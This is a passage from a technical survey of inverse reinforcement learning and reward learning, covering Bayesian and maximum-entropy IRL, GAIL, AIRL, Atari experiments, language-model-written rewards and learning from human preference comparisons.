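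| Gap, in units of τ | Long-run share of route 1 | Prior | Likelihood of the ten trips | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1/3 | 0.0010 | 10% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 1/3 | 0.0067 | 72% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 1/3 | 0.0017 | 18% |

A gap of 1.39 is the best guess, but ten trips leave a fair chance that the commuter has a much stronger preference, or no preference. A hundred trips in the same proportions would raise the probability that the gap is 1.39 to more than 99.999%.

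The observer gets these probabilities by dividing exp(Q/τ) by its sum over all actions, and this sum changes with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula for the posterior has a constant in place of this sum. Taken literally, the formula would make a reward more probable just because it raises the value of every action.

The prior represents the observer's background knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior if the observer knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states probably matter little, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range if a few states are goals. They also proved that Ng and Russell's linear program finds the single most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. The penalty λ in that program therefore represents a prior belief about how small most rewards are. In the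 three-square game, this belief determined whether the agent seemed to dislike A and B.

Keeping the whole posterior is useful when several explanations fit the expert's behaviour. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, an expert keeps returning to state 1. From there, the expert's usual action leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4, and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each, so the expert may value any of the three. An algorithm that returns one answer has to pick one of these explanations, and its output doesn't show that the other two were nearly as good.

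Ramachandran and Amir proved that an apprentice should choose its policy using the average reward under the posterior. A fixed policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its average over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore loses the least on average. But the average reward is a poor explanation of the expert. In the example, it would give some reward to all three states, which might not describe any plausible expert.

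Computing the average exactly is hard, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward and finds the best policy for it. It then proposes a small change to the reward of one state. If the new reward is more probable under the posterior, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new reward with probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the old one's. After many steps, it has visited each region of rewards about in proportion to that region's posterior probability. PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the current policy, because a small change in the reward usually leaves the best policy the same or nearly so.

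Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps their sampler needs grows only with the square of the number of states N, if the prior is uniform and no reward is larger than about 1/N. They argue that the limit on rewards is harmless because multiplying the rewards afterwards doesn't change the best policy, but this overlooks the temperature. With tiny rewards and an unchanged temperature, the modelled expert acts almost at random, so the recordings hardly affect the posterior, which makes it easy to sample. If the temperature shrinks along with the rewards, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with N.

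In experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk did clearly better than Ng and Russell's algorithm at recovering the true rewards and producing a good policy. One expert was a Q-learning agent stopped shortly before it had learned the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither makes mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model assumes, so the method tolerates some misspecification. The comparison somewhat favours PolicyWalk, though, because Ng and Russell designed their algorithm for optimal experts.

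### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to whole paths rather than single actions. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum, θ · f, of its feature totals f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They wanted a probability distribution over paths whose average feature totals match those in the recordings. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which spreads the probability as evenly as the totals allow. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons unrelated to the features.

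Maximising the entropy under these constraints makes log P(ζ) equal to θ · f plus a constant, so that

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all paths. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a whole path as the action and a temperature of 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The direction in which to change the weights has a simple form:

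gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

In the commuter example, a single feature is 1 for route 1 and 0 for route 2. A weight of 1 predicts that she takes route 1 on 73% of trips. The gradient is the observed share minus the predicted share, 0.80 − 0.73 = 0.07, so the weight should rise. A weight of 2 predicts 88%, which gives a gradient of −0.08, so the weight should fall. The gradient is zero at 1.39. If transitions are not random, the search cannot get stuck on a false peak. When it finishes, the model's expected feature totals match the commuter's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies, but to one stochastic policy rather than a mixture of several policies.

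Calculating the expected totals is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm avoids listing them by making two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the destination, where Z = 1, and works out for every state the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to get from there to the destination:

Z(s, a) = exp(reward(s)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′)

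Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The probability of choosing a in s is Z(s, a)/Z(s). The forward pass then starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how often a driver visits each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals.

Suppose three paths lead from A to B, and each has a total reward of −2. One is a direct road. The other two share a road with reward −1 to a junction J, then split into two streets with reward −1 each. On the backward pass, Z is 2e⁻¹ at J, because two streets leave J. At A, the direct road contributes e⁻² and the road to J contributes e⁻¹ × 2e⁻¹ = 2e⁻². Two thirds of drivers therefore head for J. On the forward pass, they split evenly between the two streets, so each path gets a third of the traffic.

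Ramachandran and Amir's model instead predicts that half the drivers take the direct road and a quarter take each of the others. In their model, a driver at A compares the best path available after each turn, and both turns lead to a path worth −2. Ziebart and colleagues object that the predicted traffic on a path then depends on where the forks are. On the way back from B, where all three paths split at once, the same model assigns a third of the drivers to each path. The model can even make the best policy less probable than a worse one.

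But counting paths has a drawback too. If the two streets from J go round opposite sides of a small square, most people would call them the same route. The maximum entropy model still predicts that two thirds of drivers will go through J, only because it counts the two sides of the square as separate paths.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, which covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had more than 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions at intersections. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

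Each path was described by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Every trip had its own destination, where costs stopped accumulating, but all trips shared the same feature weights. To save computation, the algorithm compared each recorded path with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives. Each model then predicted the routes of test trips from their starting points and destinations.

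| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level Boltzmann, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level Boltzmann, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

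Maximum entropy did best on every measure. Its lead in predicting routes is small, since the highest-reward path under the action-level weights came within about one percentage point on distance. Its lead in log probability is more substantial, since it gave a typical trip about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-level model did. This matters for predicting, for example, how likely a driver is to use a particular street or where a half-finished trip is going.

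By fixing motorway driving at 65 miles per hour, Ziebart and colleagues could also express the other weights in seconds, including 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment. The drivers' true preferences were unknown, so the test measures prediction and not whether these weights are right. This was the largest IRL problem, by amount of data, that Ziebart and colleagues knew of. The later Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe used over 8,000 times as many trips.

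### When luck plays a part

The 2008 method handles actions with random results only approximately, by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a driver can take a safe road with reward 0 or try a bridge that is equally likely to be open, for a reward of 4, or closed, for a reward of −4. The bridge is also worth 0 on average. But the backward pass averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴ ≈ 27.3 for the bridge and 1 for the safe road. The method therefore predicts that 96% of drivers try the bridge, as if they could choose whether it is open. An observer who used this method and saw only half of them try it would wrongly infer that drivers dislike the bridge, with a penalty of 3.3.

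Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by measuring the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. The backward pass then averages the logarithms:

log Z(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Z(s′)

The bridge now scores 0, and half the drivers try it. If we write Q for log Z(s, a) and V for log Z(s), this is the equation economists derive from hidden Gumbel shocks. The gradient is still the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. Among all models that use only the feature totals and the transition probabilities, this one also has the smallest worst-case log loss when predicting actions.

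Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tried the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five 100-step recordings by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. A maximum margin method learned a cost function that led to poor flying, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the causal entropy cost function always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. The guarantee behind this result requires quadratic costs, which the simulator used.

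### How fast the estimates improve

For the commuter, the standard error of the estimated gap after 100 trips is √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. After 10,000 trips, it runs from 1.34 to 1.44. A hundred times as many trips makes the interval ten times narrower and the squared error a hundred times smaller.

Earlier theorems for IRL in general guaranteed only that the gap between the fitted model and the best available one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that for causal entropy IRL this gap and the squared error in the weights both shrink in proportion to 1/n. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate for the weights when transitions are not random and the model is correct.

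They scale the error in each weight by how strongly that weight affects behaviour. For the commuter this factor is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the scaled squared error is 0.16 × 0.25² = 1/100. With d weights and a temperature of 1, the large-sample figure is d/n. This measure makes some estimates look better than they are. If the commuter had taken route 1 on 99 of 100 trips, the estimated gap would be 4.6 with a standard error of 1.0. A nearly perfect expert's choices are easy to predict, but they give little information about how much she dislikes the alternatives.

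The theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features, that the observer knows the temperature and the transition probabilities, and that different weights lead to different behaviour. Without this last condition, many rewards remain indistinguishable. If the expert isn't Boltzmann-rational, the estimates still converge, but on the weights that imitate her best, which may not be her own. When transitions are random, maximising the probability of the recorded actions can involve false peaks, while the method without false peaks may need more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method avoids both problems, and they report no experiments.

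Other work has extended these guarantees. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for one standard reward, selected by least squares from all those that fit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs confidence regions for several weights at once, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives confidence intervals for rewards learned from human feedback on language models.

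### Confidence intervals for flexible models

Intervals are harder to get when a neural network or another flexible method replaces the weighted sum, because small biases in the fit carry over into the answer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) starts by using the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as the reward. This reward was useless as an explanation of the maze player because it only copied her habits. But it differs from her true reward only by potential shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. A correction term then removes most of the bias from the flexible fit.

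In simulations with 10,000 recordings, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% of runs for one problem and 94.3% for another. With 2,500 recordings, the figures were 93.7% and 90.0%. These simulations met the method's main assumptions, which are that choices follow the Boltzmann formula, the analyst knows the discount factor, and every action has at least some minimum probability in every state. A rocket pilot who never accelerates dangerously would violate the last assumption.

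van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to a 1987 survey of American medical care, with 731 episodes of illness among employed people. Each day, a person decided whether to work and whether to see a physician. The researchers estimated what would happen if nobody could see a physician in the first three days. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, the discounted number of visits falls by 0.23 per episode, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.25.

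The estimated value of the patients' policy rises by 0.38, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.47, which would mean that losing access to a doctor made them better off. The estimate can rise because the calculation leaves out both the entropy bonus and the hidden shocks. A ban would help if some early visits were random mistakes, but it would make patients worse off if they had good reasons that the survey didn't record. The Boltzmann model fits both explanations equally well.

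To estimate the rewards themselves, the researchers had to fix one of them, so they set the reward for working without seeing a physician to zero. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit on the first day of illness is 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43, which includes zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. The intervals account for the limited number of patients but not for the choice of discount factor, which the researchers had to assume.

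## Neural reward functions and the first attempts on video games, 2016 onwards

The methods described so far could not have learned the rules of a video game from its screen. They needed features, so someone had to decide in advance what might matter to the expert. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) noted in *Guided Cost Learning* that one research team's features for robot table tennis included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. Most methods also needed to know the transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for a robot arm pushing a peg into a hole. And most had to solve a full planning problem each time they revised the reward. On a road map this takes two passes, but an agent that learns from screen images may need millions of frames of practice to solve it once.

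Earlier methods had each removed some of these limits. One handled unknown transitions but still represented the reward as a weighted sum of features. Another used a neural network for the reward but worked only on small problems with known transitions.

### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues removed all three limits together. They kept the maximum entropy model, but a neural network now calculates the reward R directly from the robot's state. The difficulty is Z, the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Without a map, an algorithm can only estimate it from sample runs. If the robot's current controller produces path ζ with probability q(ζ), then M runs give

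Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for the controller producing some paths more often than others.

The accuracy of this estimate depends heavily on the controller. Suppose there are 1,000 possible paths, of which ten have a reward of 0 and the rest have −10. The true Z is about 10. A random sample of fifty paths has a 61% chance of including none of the ten good ones, in which case the estimate is 0.045, more than 200 times too low. A controller that usually takes good paths needs far fewer runs, but the algorithm is still learning the reward that determines which paths are good.

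Guided cost learning improves the reward network and the controller together. The robot runs its current controller and adds the recordings to a pool. The algorithm uses the pool to adjust the reward network so that the demonstrations become more probable, then improves the controller slightly under the new reward. It repeats this cycle and never has to solve the planning problem from scratch. Because a neural network can fit a few demonstrations in absurd ways, the method also penalises rewards that fluctuate sharply over time or fail to rise during a demonstration. The second penalty assumes that the task is to reach some goal.

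They tested the method on a real robot, with a person guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial, while an earlier sampling method always failed. With a reward the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In a second task, pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time, against 10% for the earlier method and 0% with a simpler reward function in place of the neural network.

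The pouring reward worked less well when the researchers used it to train a new controller from scratch, which succeeded only 34% of the time. They concluded that for complex skills the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the original controller and discarding the reward. They also tried to learn a reward directly from camera pixels, but failed because too many different rewards fitted the demonstrations.

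### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a reward. Researchers mostly judged IRL algorithms by how well the resulting policy performed, so learning a reward first seemed an unnecessary step that took a lot of computation.

Ho and Ermon's argument uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. No two policies share the same occupancy measure. They proved that if causal entropy IRL may choose any reward, training on the reward it recovers produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. This amounts to matching a separate total for every state and action, where Abbeel and Ng had matched the totals of a few features. An algorithm can therefore try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without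 recovering a reward.

An exact match would be useless with a small set of recordings, since most states never appear in them. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, instead borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and another learns to spot them. In GAIL, a policy produces behaviour and a discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a given state and action came from the expert. The policy receives −log(1 − D) as its reward, so it earns more for behaviour that resembles the expert's. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the behaviour came from the policy.)

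Suppose the maze player turns left at the fork nine times in ten, while an apprentice reaches the fork equally often but turns left only half the time. The best discriminator gives a left turn 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and a right turn 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. The apprentice therefore receives a reward of 1.03 for going left and 0.18 for going right, and starts to go left more often. Once it also turns left nine times in ten, the discriminator gives both turns 0.5, and both receive a reward of 0.69. The same happens at every other state, so a perfectly trained GAIL ends with a constant reward, which gives a new agent no reason to prefer the coins, the ghost or the door. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore classes GAIL as imitation learning without a learned reward.

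GAIL worked well as an imitation method. On nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to train on the true reward.

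### Adversarial IRL

A small change to the discriminator makes it possible to keep a reward. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proved that a sampling version of maximum entropy IRL is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator also receives the probability with which the generator produced each example. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a practical algorithm, AIRL, by judging single steps instead of whole recordings. Their discriminator has the form

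D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π is the apprentice's current policy, which the algorithm knows, and f is a neural network. Training works as follows:

1. Start with recordings of the expert, an arbitrary policy π and an arbitrary f.
2. Run π and record what it does.
3. Adjust f so that D is high for the expert's steps and low for the apprentice's.
4. Give each of the apprentice's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π.
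5. Improve π for a while with reinforcement learning on this reward, then return to step 2.

The term −log π is the entropy bonus from causal entropy IRL, and f takes the place of the reward.

At the fork, the best D for a left turn is again 0.64 when the apprentice turns left half the time. Solving the formula for f gives exp f = 0.9, the expert's own probability of turning left. Once the apprentice matches that probability, D is 0.5 and no longer distinguishes the two players. But exp f is still 0.9, because the formula has a separate term for the apprentice's behaviour.

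An unrestricted f converges to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, log π(a | s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert with a temperature of 1, this equals the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V includes the entropy bonus. The learned f is therefore a copy of the player's habits, which Rawat and Rust gave as an extreme case.

Fu and colleagues addressed this by splitting f into two networks:

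f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, and g, which becomes the learned reward, depends only on the current state. In a deterministic environment, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g can match the true reward r while h matches the value V.

Because g depends only on the state, it cannot absorb the shaping. In the three-square game, the shaping term in square A is the same for "forward" and "stay" only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), and in square B only if Φ(B) = Φ(G). A reward that depends only on the present square can therefore contain only a constant Φ, which adds the same amount everywhere. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are not random, the true reward depends only on the state (which rules out a penalty for pushing the joystick too often), and the transitions link all the states as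 they do in this game.

In random problems with 16 states, the restricted version recovered the true reward, while the unrestricted one returned a shaped advantage. The restricted reward also transfers better to changed environments, as the experiment with the disabled ant showed. When the environment stays the same, the restriction can cost performance. The table gives average scores after training on 50 demonstrations:

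| Simulated task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL, unrestricted | AIRL, states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents a related method that needs only examples of the desired end state instead of full demonstrations, and works with images on some control tasks.

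### Catcher and Enduro

By 2018, reinforcement learning agents trained on the game score outperformed people on 70% of Atari games, while no IRL algorithm had reached human level on them. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) tried to narrow this gap by adapting AIRL to use convolutional networks, which suit images, and a fixed set of button presses. For each game, the researchers trained an expert on the true score and gave AIRL eight recordings of its play.

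One game was Catcher, where the player moves a paddle and gets 1 point for each falling block it catches and −1 for each it misses. The other was Enduro, an Atari racing game with bends, traffic and colours that change over time. This basic version of AIRL scored some points in Catcher, but in Enduro it scored zero, the same as random play.

Tucker and colleagues offered several reasons, including the size of the input. After standard preprocessing, an Atari state consists of four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. With so few recordings, a discriminator can learn to recognise the expert's particular games from incidental details.

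Rewards in games are also abrupt. A shot that misses its target by one pixel scores nothing, whereas a control task typically rewards something smooth, such as speed. A related problem arises when an expert swerves left round an obstacle in one recording and right in another. A reward network that gives both swerves similar rewards can produce a policy that goes a little way in each direction and crashes.

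Finally, adversarial training is unstable. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally assume a fixed reward, but here the reward changes whenever the discriminator trains, so the policy's value estimates become outdated.

The researchers made three changes. They trained the discriminator on several recent batches of the apprentice's play instead of only the latest 1,024 steps. After each update, they rescaled the rewards to keep their average and spread constant. In some runs, they also compressed each image into a short list of numbers before passing it to the reward network. Standard compression networks tended to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they designed one that uses the games' small number of colours to sort pixels into a few classes.

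With these changes, the best versions played Catcher nearly as well as the expert, although results varied a lot between runs. The larger batches helped most, and compression made no difference. In Enduro, the versions with larger batches scored some points, while the expert scored more than 400. They learned to accelerate and steer along the road but not to avoid other cars.

A separate test supported the explanation about incidental details. The researchers showed the discriminator new recordings of the same expert, and took an error rate above 50% as a sign that it had memorised the old ones. Larger batches greatly reduced the error rate in both games. In Enduro, compression reduced it even more than larger batches did but improved the policy's score less, so memorisation can't be the whole problem.

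These scores measure the policy and are weak evidence about the reward. The Enduro cars may have crashed because the learned reward didn't penalise collisions, or because the policy failed to learn from a reward that did. Telling which requires looking at the reward around a collision. Success in Catcher is ambiguous too, since a policy can learn to catch blocks from a reward that merely favours the expert's moves.

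### Games since then

A better check is to discard the apprentice and train a new agent on the learned reward alone. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2025) did this for two-player limit hold'em poker, using over a million decisions from online games, then played the new agent against one trained on the actual winnings. With AIRL's reward, the new agent lost 0.693 big blinds per hand, only slightly less than the 0.75 or so that a player would lose by folding every hand.

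Silue and colleagues' own method adds a term that trains the policy to copy the expert's actions, and adds noise to the apprentice's actions before they reach the discriminator. An agent trained on the resulting reward won 96 thousandths per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The reward is therefore useful for training, but the method used the unrestricted form of f, which tends to reflect the expert's habits. The recordings also left out folds, because online sites don't reveal folded cards, so they contain no direct evidence of when an expert gives up a hand.

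For games played from raw images, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report much better play than the 2018 attempt, though on different games. Their method, QVIRL, learns a probability distribution over Q-values. Calculating Q from a reward takes a whole round of reinforcement learning, but the reverse takes one step, because the reward is Q minus the discounted value of the next state. The method thus avoids both the planning problem and the unstable contest with a discriminator, and it estimates how uncertain each reward is. The table shows average game scores with 20 expert recordings:

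| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of Q-values | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL, an earlier Bayesian method | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

Several methods now play Pong almost perfectly from a small number of recordings, scoring close to the maximum of 21. One of them is behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, so a high score in Pong is not evidence that a method has learned the correct reward. QVIRL also predicted the expert's moves in new recordings much better than the other methods did, but this too is a test of behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues compared learned rewards with true ones in small grid worlds, where their 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. They report no such comparison for the Atari games. As of 2026, IRL methods can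 play some simple Atari games well from images, but these results don't show whether the methods have learned what the games reward.

### Rewards written as code

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can read a neural network's reward. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a project at Apple first released in October 2025, have a language model write the reward as a Python program. The search works like this:

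1. The language model looks at recordings of an expert and of random play, and writes a set of candidate reward functions.
2. Each candidate gets a fitness score from AIRL's discriminator formula, which is high if the candidate gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.
3. The algorithm picks candidates at random, favouring fitter ones, and shows the language model their code along with states they score badly. The language model writes revised versions.
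4. The fittest candidates survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to about 100 generations.
5. Where necessary, an agent trains on the best reward, its recordings join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

If agents still learn slowly, the language model rewrites the reward so that it rises steadily through the expert's recordings.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on simulated robots, tasks in an Android clock app and 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table gives success rates for some BabyAI levels. GRACE used eight expert recordings per task and GAIL used 2,000.

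| Level | Trained on true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls by room (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The researchers created the three new levels because the public ones might have been in the language model's training data. Two of the new levels were too hard even with the true reward, and on the third GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward. There is therefore little evidence that GRACE can infer unfamiliar goals. The BabyAI experiments also counted only the last state of each expert recording as a positive example, since play ends on success. This makes the problem closer to learning from examples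 of a goal than to inferring a goal from behaviour.

On the simulated robots, GRACE beat AIRL with 200 recordings on the ant (5,707 against 4,308, using GPT-4o) but lost on the humanoid (5,809 against 6,512). The researchers suspect that language models do poorly with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Finding one reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

People can check a reward by reading its code, without training an agent. One BabyAI program gives 100 points when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. This bonus isn't potential-based shaping, so it could in principle lead the agent to loiter. But waiting beside the target earns at most 0.5 per step, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps, so finishing the task earns more. The reward for setting a timer on Android gives the full reward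 once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. Someone reading the code can see this and decide whether it is what the user wanted.

Inspecting the code also revealed wrong goals. For the level with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. For the ball-sorting task, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. These mistakes are easy to spot in code, and the researchers say that a relevant counterexample fixes them.

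Readable code can still be hard to interpret. The reward code for a simulated hopping robot begins with a comment describing a bonus for negative values of two state variables, on the grounds that the expert's values are typically negative. This describes the expert's behaviour but not its purpose. The first line of code under the comment also penalises negative values instead of rewarding them, because it adds twice the smaller of zero and the variable.

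GRACE is also poorly suited to learning rewards from pixels. Its BabyAI programs read a grid of codes for objects and colours, but from pixels, a program for "navigate to the cat" would first have to find the cat in the image. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the code call a trained image recogniser, or combining it with a small neural network for the parts that are hard to program.

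## Learning rewards from comparisons and rankings, 2017 onwards

The methods described so far learn from someone who performs the task, but hardly anyone could control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a backflip. Almost anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip, and these judgements are also evidence about a reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this approach to two research teams that introduced it independently in 2011. They add that a judge doesn't have to be good at the task, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

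### From reward differences to probabilities

To learn from comparisons, a method needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice at a temperature of 1, with clips in place of actions. Suppose the current reward gives 3 to a clip where the maze player picks up a coin and 1 to a clip where she walks down an empty corridor. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the coin clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

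To fit the reward, an algorithm minimises the loss

loss = −Σ log P(the clip the person chose is preferred)

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the judge picks the coin clip, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If she picks the corridor, it is 2.13, and the algorithm changes the rewards much more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to reward differences. Unlike most IRL methods, it doesn't have to work out how an agent would behave under each candidate reward. It only adds up the rewards in each clip.

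### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train neural networks on video games and simulated robots. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning improves its policy under the current reward network.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
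3. The reward network trains on all the answers so far.

The researchers averaged the outputs of several reward networks and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of someone choosing the worse clip never falls below 5%, however bad that clip is.

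"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to score the agent's performance. It also hid lost lives and the ends of games, because an agent can learn something about its goal from when play stops. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games varied, even with 5,500 answers per game. When a program answered according to the true score, the agents matched or came close to score-trained agents on Beam Rider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Enduro, human answers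 worked better than training the same kind of algorithm on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so its score seldom rises, but people preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

The backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. Other agents learned to run on one leg, or to drive level with other cars in Enduro. No existing score rewards these behaviours, so the researchers could only judge them by watching.

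When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The network had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons. Asking people about the agent's latest behaviour helps to correct such mistakes, but someone must keep answering questions throughout training.

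### Learning from poor players

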